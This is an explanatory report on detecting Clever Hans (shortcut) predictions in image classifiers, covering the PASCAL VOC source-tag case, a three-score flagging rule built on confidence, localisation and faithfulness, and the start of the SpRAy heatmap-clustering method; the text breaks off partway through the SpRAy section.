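# Identifying Clever Hans predictions in image classifiers with confidence, localisation and faithfulness scores

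## What a Clever Hans prediction is

A Clever Hans prediction is an image classifier's prediction that relies on a cue unrelated to the intended task, whether or not the answer is correct. An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "horse", "car" or "boat". It may output "horse" because of the animal, or because of a line of text that appears in the corner of many horse photographs. Developers train the classifier on labelled pictures and then measure how often it is right on other labelled pictures, but this measurement does not show what in a picture produced the answer.

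### The horse

The term comes from a horse named Hans, which the mathematics teacher Wilhelm von Osten exhibited in Germany in the early 1900s. Hans appeared to count, add, read and keep track of the calendar, answering by tapping a hoof. A commission of 13 people investigated in 1904 and found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then took over the inquiry and published his results in 1907.

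As Pfungst reported in *Clever Hans*, he began by varying whether the questioner knew the answer. When the questioner had seen the numeral on a card, Hans tapped it correctly in 98% of 42 tests. When nobody present had seen it, he was right in 8% of 49. Pfungst next fitted the horse with large blinders. Hans got 89% of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, and 6% of 35 when he could not. (Smaller blinders gave muddier figures, because the horse could sometimes peer round the edge.)

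Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten. The questioner bent forward slightly after asking, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the right number, the questioner's head involuntarily jerked up very slightly, and Hans stopped. Pfungst then gave the signal on purpose. He asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but did not move until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six such tests gave similar results.

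Pfungst had thus shown that Hans relied on the cue, since he stopped answering correctly without it and gave wrong answers when it came at the wrong moment. Ordinary exhibitions did not expose this because the questioner nearly always knew the answer and stood in plain view.

### The source tag in PASCAL VOC

The standard machine case has the same structure. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues, 2016) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public benchmark of 9,963 photographs with labels for 20 classes of object. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that describes many small patches of the picture, summarises how they differ from a learned vocabulary of typical patches, and feeds the summary to a linear scoring function. The other was a deep neural network trained first on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, and then adjusted to the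 PASCAL classes.

The network was the better classifier overall. Its average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures that contain a class above pictures that do not, was 72.12% over the 20 classes, compared with 59.99% for the Fisher vector classifier. The gap was about 24 points on sheep but only about one point on horses, where the network scored 81.60% and the Fisher vector classifier 80.45%. Judging by these scores alone, both recognised horses about equally well.

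Heatmaps, which score each pixel or region of an image by its importance to one prediction, showed how the two classifiers differed. On a horse picture, the network's high scores were on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's were in the bottom left corner, on a small copyright notice, or source tag. Roughly a fifth of the horse pictures had similar tags at the bottom or bottom left, which the people who built the benchmark had not noticed.

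Because a heatmap alone is not conclusive, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) also tests the classifiers on edited pictures. When the researchers removed the source tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised a horse, while the network's output stayed virtually the same. They then placed a sports car on a green meadow. The Fisher vector classifier correctly found no horse in this picture, but it output "horse" after they pasted the source tag into the corner.

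These edits measure reliance, which in this report means how much a prediction changes when someone alters a given cue or region. The edits only show the tag's effect on individual pictures. The evidence for the class as a whole is that the Fisher vector heatmaps, averaged over a sample of horse pictures, still showed high scores in the bottom left corner. The tag can't explain the whole 80.45%, because about four-fifths of the horse pictures had no tag. Many of those untagged pictures came from show-jumping events, and in them the classifier used hurdles and other surroundings. Grouping the heatmaps by similarity revealed the same pattern.

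Lapuschkin and colleagues give two reasons why the Fisher vector classifier picked up the tag and the neural network did not. The Fisher vector design computes separate summaries for fixed areas of the picture, which makes it easy to put weight on a cue that always appears in the same place. PASCAL VOC is also small, whereas the network had already learned features from far more varied pictures. Other neural networks may still pick up the tag. In *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020), a VGG16 network trained on the same PASCAL data also gave the tag high importance, and *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) reports the same effect. Both findings rest on heatmaps of example pictures, so they are weaker evidence than the cut-and-paste check.

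Test accuracy hides such faults because developers usually draw the test images from the same source as the training images. As Delzer and Bender (2026) note in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, the test images often contain the same misleading correlation, so predictions based on it are counted as correct. The classifier starts to fail when the cue moves or disappears.

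More recent models have the same problem. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) studied CLIP, a network that learned from matching images with text, and trained a simple classifier on its output to separate eight kinds of truck. They found that CLIP's representation of garbage trucks relied on a text logo in the lower left corner. Accuracy fell from 85.0% on the original pictures to 80.5% when they inserted the logo into every picture, so that it no longer distinguished one class from another. A more serious case was a COVID-19 classifier built on a related X-ray model. It reached 88.6% accuracy with both classes weighted equally, but it labelled as positive 40% of the COVID-negative X-rays from one of its two data sources.

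### One prediction or a habit of the model

The Fisher vector classifier is a Clever Hans classifier, meaning that it relies on a shortcut systematically across many images. But its predictions are not necessarily all Clever Hans predictions. Its heatmaps highlighted the wheels for "bicycle" and mostly the wool for "sheep", and both features are part of the object.

A classifier with no known fault can also make a single prediction for a bad reason. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020) treats the problem image by image. Its examples include pictures in which a ResNet50 network correctly output "person" while the heatmap's peak fell on a horse or a motorbike. The network also output "person" for a picture containing a motorbike and no person. If the motorbike produced this wrong answer, it is as much a Clever Hans prediction as the correct ones.

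The difference affects what counts as evidence. The edited sports car shows that one prediction depended on the tag. The fall from 85.0% to 80.5% on trucks shows a tendency of the classifier, but it does not identify which original pictures the classifier got right because of a logo. Delzer and Bender make a similar distinction between local explanation methods, which account for one decision, and global ones, which describe the model as a whole. A heatmap is local, so showing a tendency requires many heatmaps or an edit applied to a whole set of pictures.

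### Shortcut or useful context

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but does not belong to what the classifier is supposed to recognise. A source tag is clearly a shortcut, but it is harder to decide whether rails under a train are one. In the 2016 study, Lapuschkin and colleagues found that the Fisher vector classifier used rail tracks as evidence for "train" and tableware as evidence for "dining table", and they considered both sensible. They had more reservations about the classifier recognising boats mainly by the water beneath them. Given a picture of a shipwreck on land, it output "aeroplane".

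Whether rails or water count as a shortcut depends on how the task is defined. The pixels don't settle it, and trains appear on rails and boats on water well beyond any one dataset. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines $F_{\text{relevant}}$ as the set of input features relevant to solving the task as intended. A correlation between the label and any feature outside this set is spurious, however strong it is, and a model takes a shortcut when it bases its decision on one. In the survey's example, a classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The lake behind the bird is a shortcut if the task is to judge by the bird, but it becomes the relevant feature, and the plumage a spurious one, if the task is to judge by habitat.

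The survey also distinguishes correlations that exist in the world, such as waterbirds on water, from those introduced by data collection, such as a photographer's signature that appears on images of only one class. The PASCAL source tag is of the second kind. Hardly anyone would defend relying on such a cue, so most of the disagreement is about correlations that exist in the world.

People therefore have to decide which correlations are objectionable, and they do not all use the same test. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, began with 65 research papers and found that very few relied on a formal causal definition. They describe four grounds on which researchers object to a correlation: it is irrelevant to the task, it will not carry over to new data, a human would not use it, or it does social or ethical harm. At least the first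 three objections apply to the source tag. Arguably only the first applies to rails, and only if one insists that a train classifier must recognise the train itself.

When the other grounds don't decide whether a prediction counts as Clever Hans, the harm it does can. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) used 250 search-engine pictures of doctors and 250 of nurses to train a network to tell the two apart. Men made up 78% of the doctors and women 93% of the nurses. Heatmaps showed that the network relied on face and hairstyle, and it labelled several female doctors as nurses. After the researchers increased the share of female doctors and male nurses in the training set, keeping its size the same, test accuracy rose from 82% to 90%.

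No detector can derive this judgement from the model alone. A person has to supply it by outlining the object in advance, looking at heatmaps afterwards, or choosing what to alter.

### Confidence, heatmaps and outlines

Confidence is the score, usually between 0 and 1, that the classifier gives to a class. A high score means that the classifier separates this class sharply from the alternatives. It does not mean that the object is in the image, let alone that the object produced the score. Selvaraju and colleagues made changes too small to see to a picture of a dog and a cat, and a VGG-16 network then classified it as "airliner" with a confidence above 0.9999.

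An explanation method is a procedure that produces a heatmap. The horse study used layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the classifier's output backwards through the layers until every pixel has a share and the shares add up to the output. Grad-CAM is a simpler method that works on convolutional networks. The layers of these networks produce feature maps. Each map is a coarse grid of numbers showing where in the picture a learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM normally uses the maps from the last convolutional layer and has three steps.

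1. Run the picture through the network and take the raw score $y^c$ for the class $c$. Compute its gradient with respect to every cell of every feature map, $\partial y^c / \partial A^k_{ij}$. This says how much the score would rise if the number in row $i$, column $j$ of map $k$ rose a little.

2. Average the gradients over the $Z$ cells of each map. The result is one weight per map, which expresses how much that pattern counts towards the class:

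$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

3. Multiply each map by its weight, add the maps together cell by cell, and set negative totals to zero, so that only evidence in favour of the class remains:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big)$$

Suppose only two feature maps contribute to the "horse" score, one that responds to legs and has weight 0.5, and one that responds to printed text and has weight 2. A cell with a leg response of 4 and no text response scores 0.5 × 4 = 2, while a cell with a text response of 3 and no leg response scores 2 × 3 = 6, so the heatmap peaks on the text.

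Software then stretches the grid to the size of the picture. The grid is coarse, 14 by 14 cells for VGG-16 and 7 by 7 for ResNet50. On a picture 224 pixels wide, each ResNet50 cell covers a square 32 pixels across, which could easily hold both a source tag and a good deal of grass.

To check whether a heatmap falls on the object, a program also needs to know where the object is. Human annotators mark the location with either a bounding box, which is an upright rectangle drawn tightly around the object, or a segmentation mask, which labels every pixel as object or not. Masks are more exact but take more work to draw. The 2016 study used boxes to compare importance outside and inside the object, and it notes that boxes include some background. For example, when an aeroplane is photographed at take-off, its body slants and sky fills much of the box.

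### Counting a detector's mistakes

A detector of Clever Hans predictions can make two kinds of error. A missed case is a Clever Hans prediction that it does not flag, and a false alarm is a flagged prediction that does not rely on a shortcut. The table shows invented counts for 1,000 predictions, of which 100 rely on a shortcut.

| | Rests on a shortcut | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 30 (false alarms) | 90 |
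| Not flagged | 40 (missed cases) | 870 | 910 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of Clever Hans predictions that the detector flags, here 60 of 100, or 60%. The false alarm rate is the share of sound predictions that it flags, 30 of 900, or 3.3%. Precision is the share of flagged predictions that are Clever Hans predictions, 60 of 90, or 67%. Precision depends heavily on how common Clever Hans predictions are. With the same recall and false alarm rate but only 10 Clever Hans predictions in the 1,000, the detector would flag 6 of them along with 33 sound predictions, and precision would drop to 15%.

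Many detectors produce a suspicion score and flag whatever exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false alarm rate, and the ROC curve plots one against the other over all thresholds. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen Clever Hans prediction gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen sound one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation. The AUC measures how well the scores rank the images, but it does not determine where to set the threshold.

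Filling in such a table requires knowing which predictions rest on a shortcut. This is easiest when researchers have planted the shortcut themselves. For ordinary photographs, someone has to identify these predictions, and there are three positions on how to do it.

*Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* argues that inspecting explanations one at a time is too laborious, and proposes automatically flagging every image on which the model's confidence is high, the heatmap misses the object, and the heatmap passes a test of faithfulness to the model. Lapuschkin and colleagues, in the 2019 paper, also want to avoid going through heatmaps one at a time, but they have a program sort the heatmaps into groups and a person who knows the task judge what each group has in common. The third position, in effect Pfungst's, is that a heatmap can raise the suspicion that a prediction rests on a cue,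 and that the way to find out is to change the cue and see whether the prediction changes.

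## The case for a three-score rule

The preprint *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, released in December 2020 by researchers at Huawei and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, proposed a rule for automatically flagging Clever Hans predictions. Li, Shi and colleagues (2021) then published a nine-page version, *An Experimental Study of Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, at KDD, a data-mining conference. Most of the preprint compares explanation methods, using scores chosen to grade heatmaps. The rule appears near the end and applies those scores to predictions.

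### The rule

The argument behind the rule is that a Clever Hans prediction will usually be confident and will rest on the wrong part of the picture. A heatmap can reveal this only if it reflects what the network actually used. The flagged set is therefore the overlap of three sets of images:

$$\{I_{CH}\} = \{I : f_c(I) > \theta_c\} \cap \{I : M_{loc}(I) < \theta_l\} \cap \{I : M_{faith}(I) > \theta_f\}$$

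Here $f_c(I)$ is the confidence for class $c$ on image $I$, $M_{loc}$ is a localisation score, $M_{faith}$ is a faithfulness score, and each $\theta$ is a threshold chosen by the user. The researchers applied the rule to PASCAL VOC and to COCO, a larger set of everyday photographs with 80 object classes. Images in both sets often contain objects from several classes, and the network scores each class separately. The rule therefore flags pairs of an image and a class, so it can flag a street scene for "person" but not for "car".

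The confidence condition removes images for which the network had low confidence in the class, regardless of whether the prediction was correct. The localisation condition removes images whose heatmap falls on the object, which should exclude most of a good classifier's predictions. The faithfulness condition helps avoid mistaking a bad heatmap for a fault in the model. An explanation method can highlight a patch of grass that has no effect on the output, and without some check the grass would look like a shortcut.

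Three scores that can each be high or low give eight combinations. The researchers interpret only the flagged combination, but the most likely interpretation of the others follows from what the scores measure.

| Confidence | Localisation | Faithfulness | Likeliest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | High | **Flagged.** The prediction probably rests on something outside the object |
| High | Low | Low | The heatmap misses the object but also fails to track the output, so it says little about the model |
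| High | High | High | The prediction probably rests on the object, or on a cue inside its outline |
| High | High | Low | The heatmap falls on the object, but the real evidence may lie elsewhere; a possible missed case |
| Low | Low | High | The surroundings weakly suggest the class |
| Low | Low | Low | Nothing to conclude |
| Low | High | High | The network finds the object but only weakly, perhaps because it is small or half hidden |
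| Low | High | Low | The network barely registers the class, and the heatmap may be on the object by luck |

The rule flags only the first row. A shortcut printed on the object itself, such as a company logo on the side of a lorry, would normally fall in the third row, so the rule would miss it.

### Measuring localisation

The simplest localisation score is the pointing game. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, introduced it to compare explanation methods. A program takes the highest point of the heatmap for a given class and checks whether it lies on an annotated object of that class. If it does, the image counts as a hit, and otherwise as a miss. Over a set of images,

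$$\mathrm{PG} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}}$$

Zhang and colleagues computed this score for each class and averaged the results across classes. They also expanded each object's outline by 15 pixels to make the comparison fair to very coarse heatmaps. On a single image the score can only be 0 or 1, so any threshold between those values has the same effect, and a single stray pixel can decide the outcome.

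Because the pointing game ignores everything except the peak, the preprint adds a second score, the ratio of the intersection to the salient region (IoSR). The salient region $S$ contains every pixel whose importance exceeds a set fraction of the heatmap's maximum, by default one half. With $M$ for the object's mask,

$$\mathrm{IoSR} = \frac{|M \cap S|}{|S|}, \qquad S = \{p : E(p) > 0.5 \times \max E\}$$

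where $E(p)$ is the importance of pixel $p$. The result is the share of the salient area that lies on the object.

*Shared Interest* (Boggust, Hoover and colleagues, 2021) uses the same ratio under the name Saliency Coverage. It also uses a stricter ratio, intersection over union, which divides the shared area by the total area that the heatmap and mask cover together. This stricter ratio would suit the rule badly because it penalises a heatmap for highlighting only part of the object. Suppose a horse fills 40 cells of a grid and the heatmap highlights five cells, all on its head. IoSR is 5/5 = 1, but intersection over union is 5/40 = 0.125, which looks like a miss. A classifier may well need only the head to recognise a horse, so the preprint does not require a good heatmap to cover the whole object.

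Both localisation scores need images annotated with boxes or masks, which datasets collected only for classification often lack. MindSpore's explanation toolkit, for example, requires a dataset with bounding boxes whenever the user selects the localisation score (*Using MindInsight Visualization*).

Localisation scores also rest on an awkward assumption. Nobody knows in advance which pixels a network relied on, so *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* assumes that a well-trained classifier uses the object, and grades heatmaps by whether they highlight it. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) had already objected to this approach in *RISE*, using the example of a car on a road. If the classifier outputs "car" because of the road, a heatmap that highlights the road is correct but gets a low localisation score.

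The rule is meant to find the pictures on which the assumption fails. A low localisation score may then mean that the classifier used something other than the object, or that the explanation method missed what the classifier used. The preprint acknowledges that the score cannot separate these two possibilities. The rule therefore depends on the faithfulness condition to tell them apart.

### Measuring faithfulness

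For faithfulness the preprint uses the insertion test from the same paper by Petsiuk and colleagues. It works as follows.

1. Blur the picture heavily and record the network's output for the class.
2. Put the original pixels back in batches, beginning with the ones that the heatmap ranks highest, and record the output after each batch.
3. Subtract the output on the blurred picture from each of the later outputs, and average the results.

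This average is the area under the insertion curve (iAUC). If $I_0$ is the blurred picture and $I_N$ is the fully restored one,

$$\mathrm{iAUC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big(f_c(I_k) - f_c(I_0)\big)$$

A good ranking makes the output rise early, which raises the average. The subtraction is specific to the preprint. Petsiuk and colleagues took the area under the raw output curve, so every heatmap would get a higher result if the network already gave the blurred picture a high score.

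The starting picture is blurred because pixels pasted onto plain grey create sharp edges, and a network may mistake an oval patch for a balloon. Blurring reduces this problem, although half-restored pictures still look unlike anything in the training data.

The last batch restores the complete picture, so the last output in the sum is the confidence. Unless some partly restored picture scores higher than the whole one, iAUC cannot exceed the confidence minus the output on the blurred picture. The faithfulness condition therefore partly repeats the confidence condition. If the faithfulness threshold is 0.5, a prediction with a confidence of 0.4 will almost never pass, and two of the eight rows in the table will be nearly empty.

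The same limit could make the rule miss shortcuts that survive blurring. Suppose a network predicts "aeroplane" with confidence 0.95 on a picture and 0.50 on the blurred version, because a blurred sky is still blue. The iAUC is then at most about 0.45, so with a threshold of 0.5 the rule does not flag this picture, however well the heatmap ranks the pixels.

### One image worked through

In an invented example, a network classifies a photograph of a small boat on a lake as "boat" with a confidence of 0.95. The heatmap is a 7 by 7 grid, rescaled so that its highest value is 1. Five cells exceed 0.5. Four of them, with values of 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, lie on the water outside the box around the boat, and the fifth, with a value of 0.6, lies inside it.

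The peak is outside the box, so the pointing game gives 0. One of the five salient cells is inside, so IoSR is 1/5 = 0.2.

For the insertion test, a program restores the blurred picture a quarter at a time in the order of the heatmap.

| Share of picture restored | Output for "boat" | Rise over the blurred picture |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | |
| 25% | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 75% | 0.90 | 0.85 |
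| 100% | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The four rises average (0.55 + 0.80 + 0.85 + 0.90) / 4 = 0.775, which is the iAUC.

Suppose the thresholds are 0.9 for confidence, 0.3 for localisation and 0.5 for faithfulness. The rule flags the image because its confidence score of 0.95 is above 0.9, its localisation score of 0.2 is below 0.3 and its faithfulness score of 0.775 is above 0.5.

Small changes would alter the result. If one of the salient cells on the water were on the boat instead, IoSR would be 0.4 and the rule would no longer flag the image. With the pointing game as the localisation score, the rule would still flag it as long as the peak stayed on the water. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.65 in the original example would remove the only boat cell from the salient region, and IoSR would fall to 0.

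The iAUC is also weaker evidence about the water than it may seem. A quarter of 49 cells is about 12, so the first batch contains the five salient cells and roughly seven others, which could easily include the rest of a small boat. The jump to 0.60 shows that the most highly ranked quarter of the picture contains strong evidence for "boat", but not that the water alone would have produced the jump.

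### Which heatmap to use

Localisation and faithfulness scores both depend on the explanation method, so anyone using the rule has to choose one. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* compares seven methods on PASCAL VOC 2012 and COCO 2017, using ResNet50 and VGG16. The scores below are averages over both datasets and both networks, and higher is better in every column.

| Method | How it scores a pixel or region | Pointing game | IoSR | iAUC |
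|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Output change for a tiny change in the pixel | 0.536 | 0.435 | 0.282 |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradient, discarding negative signals at each layer | 0.551 | 0.470 | 0.384 |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients added up on the way from a reference image to the picture | 0.557 | 0.458 | 0.286 |
| Grad-CAM | Weighted sum of the last feature maps | 0.754 | 0.577 | 0.430 |
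| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | Class signal sent back through positive connections, minus the signal for "not this class" | 0.709 | 0.582 | 0.397 |
| Occlusion | Fall in output when a square covers the region | 0.512 | 0.389 | 0.308 |
| RISE | Average output over random masks that leave the pixel visible | 0.750 | 0.217 | 0.434 |

Grad-CAM and RISE score almost the same on the pointing game and iAUC, but Grad-CAM averages 0.577 on IoSR and RISE only 0.217, the lowest of the seven methods. This is the most important difference in the table for the three-score rule. With the worked example's localisation threshold of 0.3, the average RISE heatmap would count as missing the object, and the rule would flag many confident predictions just because RISE spreads its importance widely.

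The cause lies in how RISE works. Petsiuk and colleagues cover a picture with random masks (4,000 for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50), run the network on each masked copy, and add up the masks, weighting each by the network's output for that copy. The preprint attributes the low IoSR to masked pictures looking unnatural, which affects the outputs. The arithmetic may also contribute. If the output averages 0.7 over the masks that leave the most important pixel visible, and 0.4 over those that leave an unimportant pixel visible, then the threshold of half the maximum is 0.35. The unimportant pixel therefore counts as salient, as does nearly everything else in the picture, unless the software first subtracts the lowest value from the whole map.

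RISE could still be used in the rule if the pointing game supplied the localisation score, since the peak of its heatmap is about as reliable as Grad-CAM's. Contrastive excitation backpropagation has the best IoSR by a very small margin, with a somewhat lower iAUC. Guided backpropagation looks acceptable on iAUC but fails another check in the preprint, which compares the heatmaps for the classes with the highest and lowest confidence. Its two heatmaps correlate at 0.99, so they cannot show what the network used for either class.

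In the pointing game, Petsiuk and colleagues found that RISE on VGG16 scored 87% on PASCAL VOC 2007 and 51% on COCO, where many objects are small and share the picture with others. Zhang and colleagues report that always pointing at the centre of the picture scores 69.5% on VOC and 27.7% on COCO. RISE's peak therefore lies off the object about half the time on COCO. It is hard to believe that about half of these predictions rest on something other than the object, so a low localisation score probably often means only that the saliency map missed it.

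Grad-CAM also has a weakness with ResNet50, the network the researchers went on to use. They made artificial pictures by pasting objects from COCO into photographs of scenes, then trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. A good heatmap should give the object a much larger share of the total importance for the object network than for the scene network. Grad-CAM's difference was 0.205 with ResNet50, the smallest of the five methods tested, but 0.693 with VGG16, the second largest. The researchers attribute the lower ResNet50 result to Grad-CAM's coarser grid on that network, which makes the heatmap spill over the object's edges. If an object is small, that spill alone could push IoSR below a threshold.

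### What the rule found

The case study in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* nevertheless uses Grad-CAM with ResNet50. It shows a selection of flagged pictures, all with a pointing-game score of 0.

In the PASCAL VOC examples, the heatmaps for some "person" pictures peak on a horse or a motorbike. The researchers suggest that people often appear with horses and motorbikes in the training pictures. In the COCO examples, the network recognises a tennis racket by the court, a baseball glove by the player's outfit, and skis by the ski poles.

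These findings are plausible, and they look different from the source tag on the horse pictures. Rackets really are found on courts, as trains are found on rails, so the courts are not in the photographs by accident. Still, because "tennis racket" is the label for an object, most people would probably call the court a shortcut.

Four years before the 2020 preprint, Zhang and colleagues showed a heatmap for "skis" that peaked on the ski poles, and another for "sink" that peaked on the tap. They listed both as typical failures of their method in the pointing game, and explained that the two objects in each pair often appear together. The 2020 preprint treats the same kind of picture as a discovery about the classifier. The faithfulness score, printed beneath each picture along with the confidence, should justify this change of interpretation. The 2020 researchers did not remove the ski poles,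 or paste them into a picture without skis, to see whether the output changed.

The network provided some evidence of that kind when it mistakenly labelled a picture of a motorbike with nobody on it "person". The suspected cue is present and the object is missing, much as in the picture of a sports car with a pasted source tag. This comparison is less controlled, because nobody has shown the network the same scene without the motorbike, and something else in the scene may have led to the label. But the mistake supports the claim that motorbikes count as evidence for "person" in this network.

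### Pictures that have no box

The rule cannot score the motorbike picture, because both localisation scores compare the heatmap for "person" with an outline of a person, and this picture has none. The pointing game counts a hit when the heatmap's peak lies on an annotated object of the class, so a hit is impossible here. The mask for IoSR is empty, so the ratio is 0 for any heatmap. A program could either leave such pictures out or keep the zero. If it keeps the zero, it will mark every confident false detection as badly localised, including ordinary mistakes that involve no shortcut, such as taking a statue or a coat on a hook for a person.

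Using the outline of whatever object the picture does contain makes matters worse. Boggust and colleagues do this when they compute the heatmap for the class that the network output and compare it with the annotation for the correct label. In one of their examples the label is "moped", the network outputs "church", and the heatmap covers a church in the background. The low overlap is informative there, but only about a second object that the label leaves out. For the motorbike picture, the heatmap for "person" would probably fall inside the motorbike's outline, so localisation would be high and the three-score rule would not flag the picture.

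The rule therefore covers only pictures in which the object is present and somebody has outlined it. Checking these pictures is useful because a shortcut tends to give the right answer on them, so test accuracy doesn't reveal it. But most of the harm comes from other pictures, in which the cue appears without the object. The researchers found their example of this by going through the network's errors separately.

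### What the preprint leaves out

The rule has three thresholds, but the preprint gives no values for them. It also does not report how many pictures the rule flagged, or out of how many. The researchers selected the examples as representative or interesting, so the examples cannot show how often the rule is right.

Even with those numbers, nobody could work out the rule's error rates, because *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* does not label which predictions on its photographs rest on a shortcut. The researchers planted objects in scenes to grade the heatmaps. They could also have planted a shortcut and counted how often the rule caught it, but they did not.

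*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) reports such a test for classifiers that take an image and a text together. Its detector measures how much each prediction depends on the image, the text and their interaction, and flags predictions whose profile is unusual compared with a reference set. The researchers planted markers in pictures of handwritten digits and in chest X-rays, and other markers in the accompanying text. At a stated threshold, the detector flagged every image shortcut in the evaluation and 73.8% of the text shortcuts, with no false alarms on the clean inputs. Planted markers are probably easier to catch than a shortcut like a tennis court, and the result doesn't show whether the three-score rule works. But the study reports recall and a false alarm count, and neither is available for the rule.

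The three-score rule also lacks a statistical test for the classifier as a whole. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) criticises most work of this type for examining images one at a time, without a statistical test across the dataset. The rule can return 40 pictures of people on motorbikes, but it can't test whether 40 is more than one would expect from coarse heatmaps and small objects.

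### A short list for inspection

The best argument for the rule is that it saves people from looking through every heatmap, which makes it useful even if it is wrong about some pictures. For the 40,137 validation pictures of an earlier edition of COCO, Zhang and colleagues had to compute about 116,000 heatmaps, one for each class in each picture. Looking through them at ten seconds each would take more than 320 hours. The rule can cut this to a list that a person can finish in an afternoon, and it needs only the classifier, an explanation method and bounding boxes, which datasets like COCO already have.

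For this purpose, Clever Hans predictions only need to be more common on the list than off it. In the invented counts from the previous section, 60 of the 90 flagged predictions rested on a shortcut, whereas a reviewer who opened 90 pictures at random would expect to find 9. Checking the 30 false alarms takes a few minutes, and they do no further damage because the reviewer makes the final judgement. The rule also doesn't require anyone to suspect a particular shortcut, such as tennis courts, beforehand.

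Boggust and colleagues offer some evidence that sorting by such scores helps. Their eight patterns are based on the overlap between heatmap and annotation and on whether the prediction is correct, with no faithfulness condition. The pattern closest to a Clever Hans prediction combines a correct answer with little overlap, as when a network recognises a snowmobile by the rider's helmet. In one trial, a dermatologist spent 30 minutes using pictures sorted in this way to examine a network that classified skin lesions as malignant or benign. The network had a balanced accuracy of 82%, but the sorted pictures showed that it often relied on skin at the edge of the picture, or on artefacts that appeared only in the dataset's benign pictures. The dermatologist said "I would discard the model" because there were so many such cases, though a few would not have been a concern.

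The session involved only one expert and one network, with no second expert looking at unsorted pictures for comparison. But it showed why a person has to read the list. The dermatologist was especially interested in pictures where the heatmap covered the skin around the lesion as well as the lesion itself, because cancerous cells can extend beyond a lesion's visible edge. These heatmaps might otherwise have looked like faults. In another trial, with a model that rated beer reviews from their text, a researcher who looked at the low-overlap cases found that some of the human annotations were incomplete or wrong. A low localisation score can therefore result from the annotation as well as from the classifier or the heatmap.

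The defence holds only if people use the list to find faults. If the list contains 50 pictures of tennis rackets with the heatmap on the court, someone can check whether the classifier relies on the court and perhaps retrain it. The researchers suggest masking the highlighted areas and training again, but did not try it. An empty list is weak evidence that the classifier is sound, because the thresholds may have been too strict, or the shortcut may lie inside the outlines or have survived the blurring. A reviewer would have to look at the unflagged pictures to notice any of these problems.

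## The case for grouping heatmaps and having people judge them

The three-score rule tests one picture at a time, but a classifier that has learned a shortcut uses it repeatedly. If a source tag in the corner makes the classifier output "horse" for one picture, it probably does so for dozens of others, and the heatmaps of those pictures will look alike. A program can group all the heatmaps for a class by similarity without knowing where the object is. A person then looks at a few pictures from each group and decides whether the classifier had a good reason for its answer. The reviewer can accept rails as evidence for "train" and reject a source tag, whereas a bounding-box test treats everything outside the box as equally suspect.

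### How SpRAy sorts heatmaps

Lapuschkin and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure called Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy). It handles one class at a time.

1. Compute a heatmap for every picture of the class, using layer-wise relevance propagation.

2. Shrink the heatmaps to a common size. The researchers used a grid of 20 by 20 cells and added up the importance within each cell. Grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50 gave much the same results.

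3. Build a similarity graph by linking each heatmap to the $k$ heatmaps most like it. The researchers set $k = \log n$ for $n$ pictures, which is about 7 for 1,000 pictures. In the matrix $W$, the entry $w_{ij}$ is 1 if either heatmap is among the other's $k$ nearest, and 0 otherwise.

4. Count the links of each heatmap, put the counts on the diagonal of a matrix $D$, and compute the eigenvalues of the graph Laplacian, $L = D - W$. The number of eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of groups with no links between them. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so their eigenvalues are only close to zero, and a sudden jump to the next eigenvalue (an eigengap) suggests how many groups there are.

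5. Assign each heatmap to a group with a standard clustering algorithm, using the eigenvectors as coordinates.

6. Show the groups to a person. A program can also draw the heatmaps as points on a flat map, with similar ones close together.

Suppose there are only five heatmaps. Three peak on a source tag and all have links to one another, and two peak on a horse and have a link to each other. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2, 3 and 3, and the two zeros indicate two groups. If one tag heatmap also has a link to one horse heatmap, the eigenvalues become roughly 0, 0.52, 2.31, 3 and 4.17. Only one is now zero, but the largest jump still comes after the second, so the answer is still two groups. (The researchers used a rescaled version of $L$, which lets them compare classes with different numbers of pictures.)

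### Horses and aeroplanes

For the Fisher vector classifier, the "horse" heatmaps fell into four groups: one for the horse and rider, one for the hurdles and other surroundings, and two for the source tag, in portrait and in landscape pictures. The tag probably forms two groups because resizing both formats to the same grid puts it in different cells. A reviewer can see immediately that these two groups reflect the same strategy.

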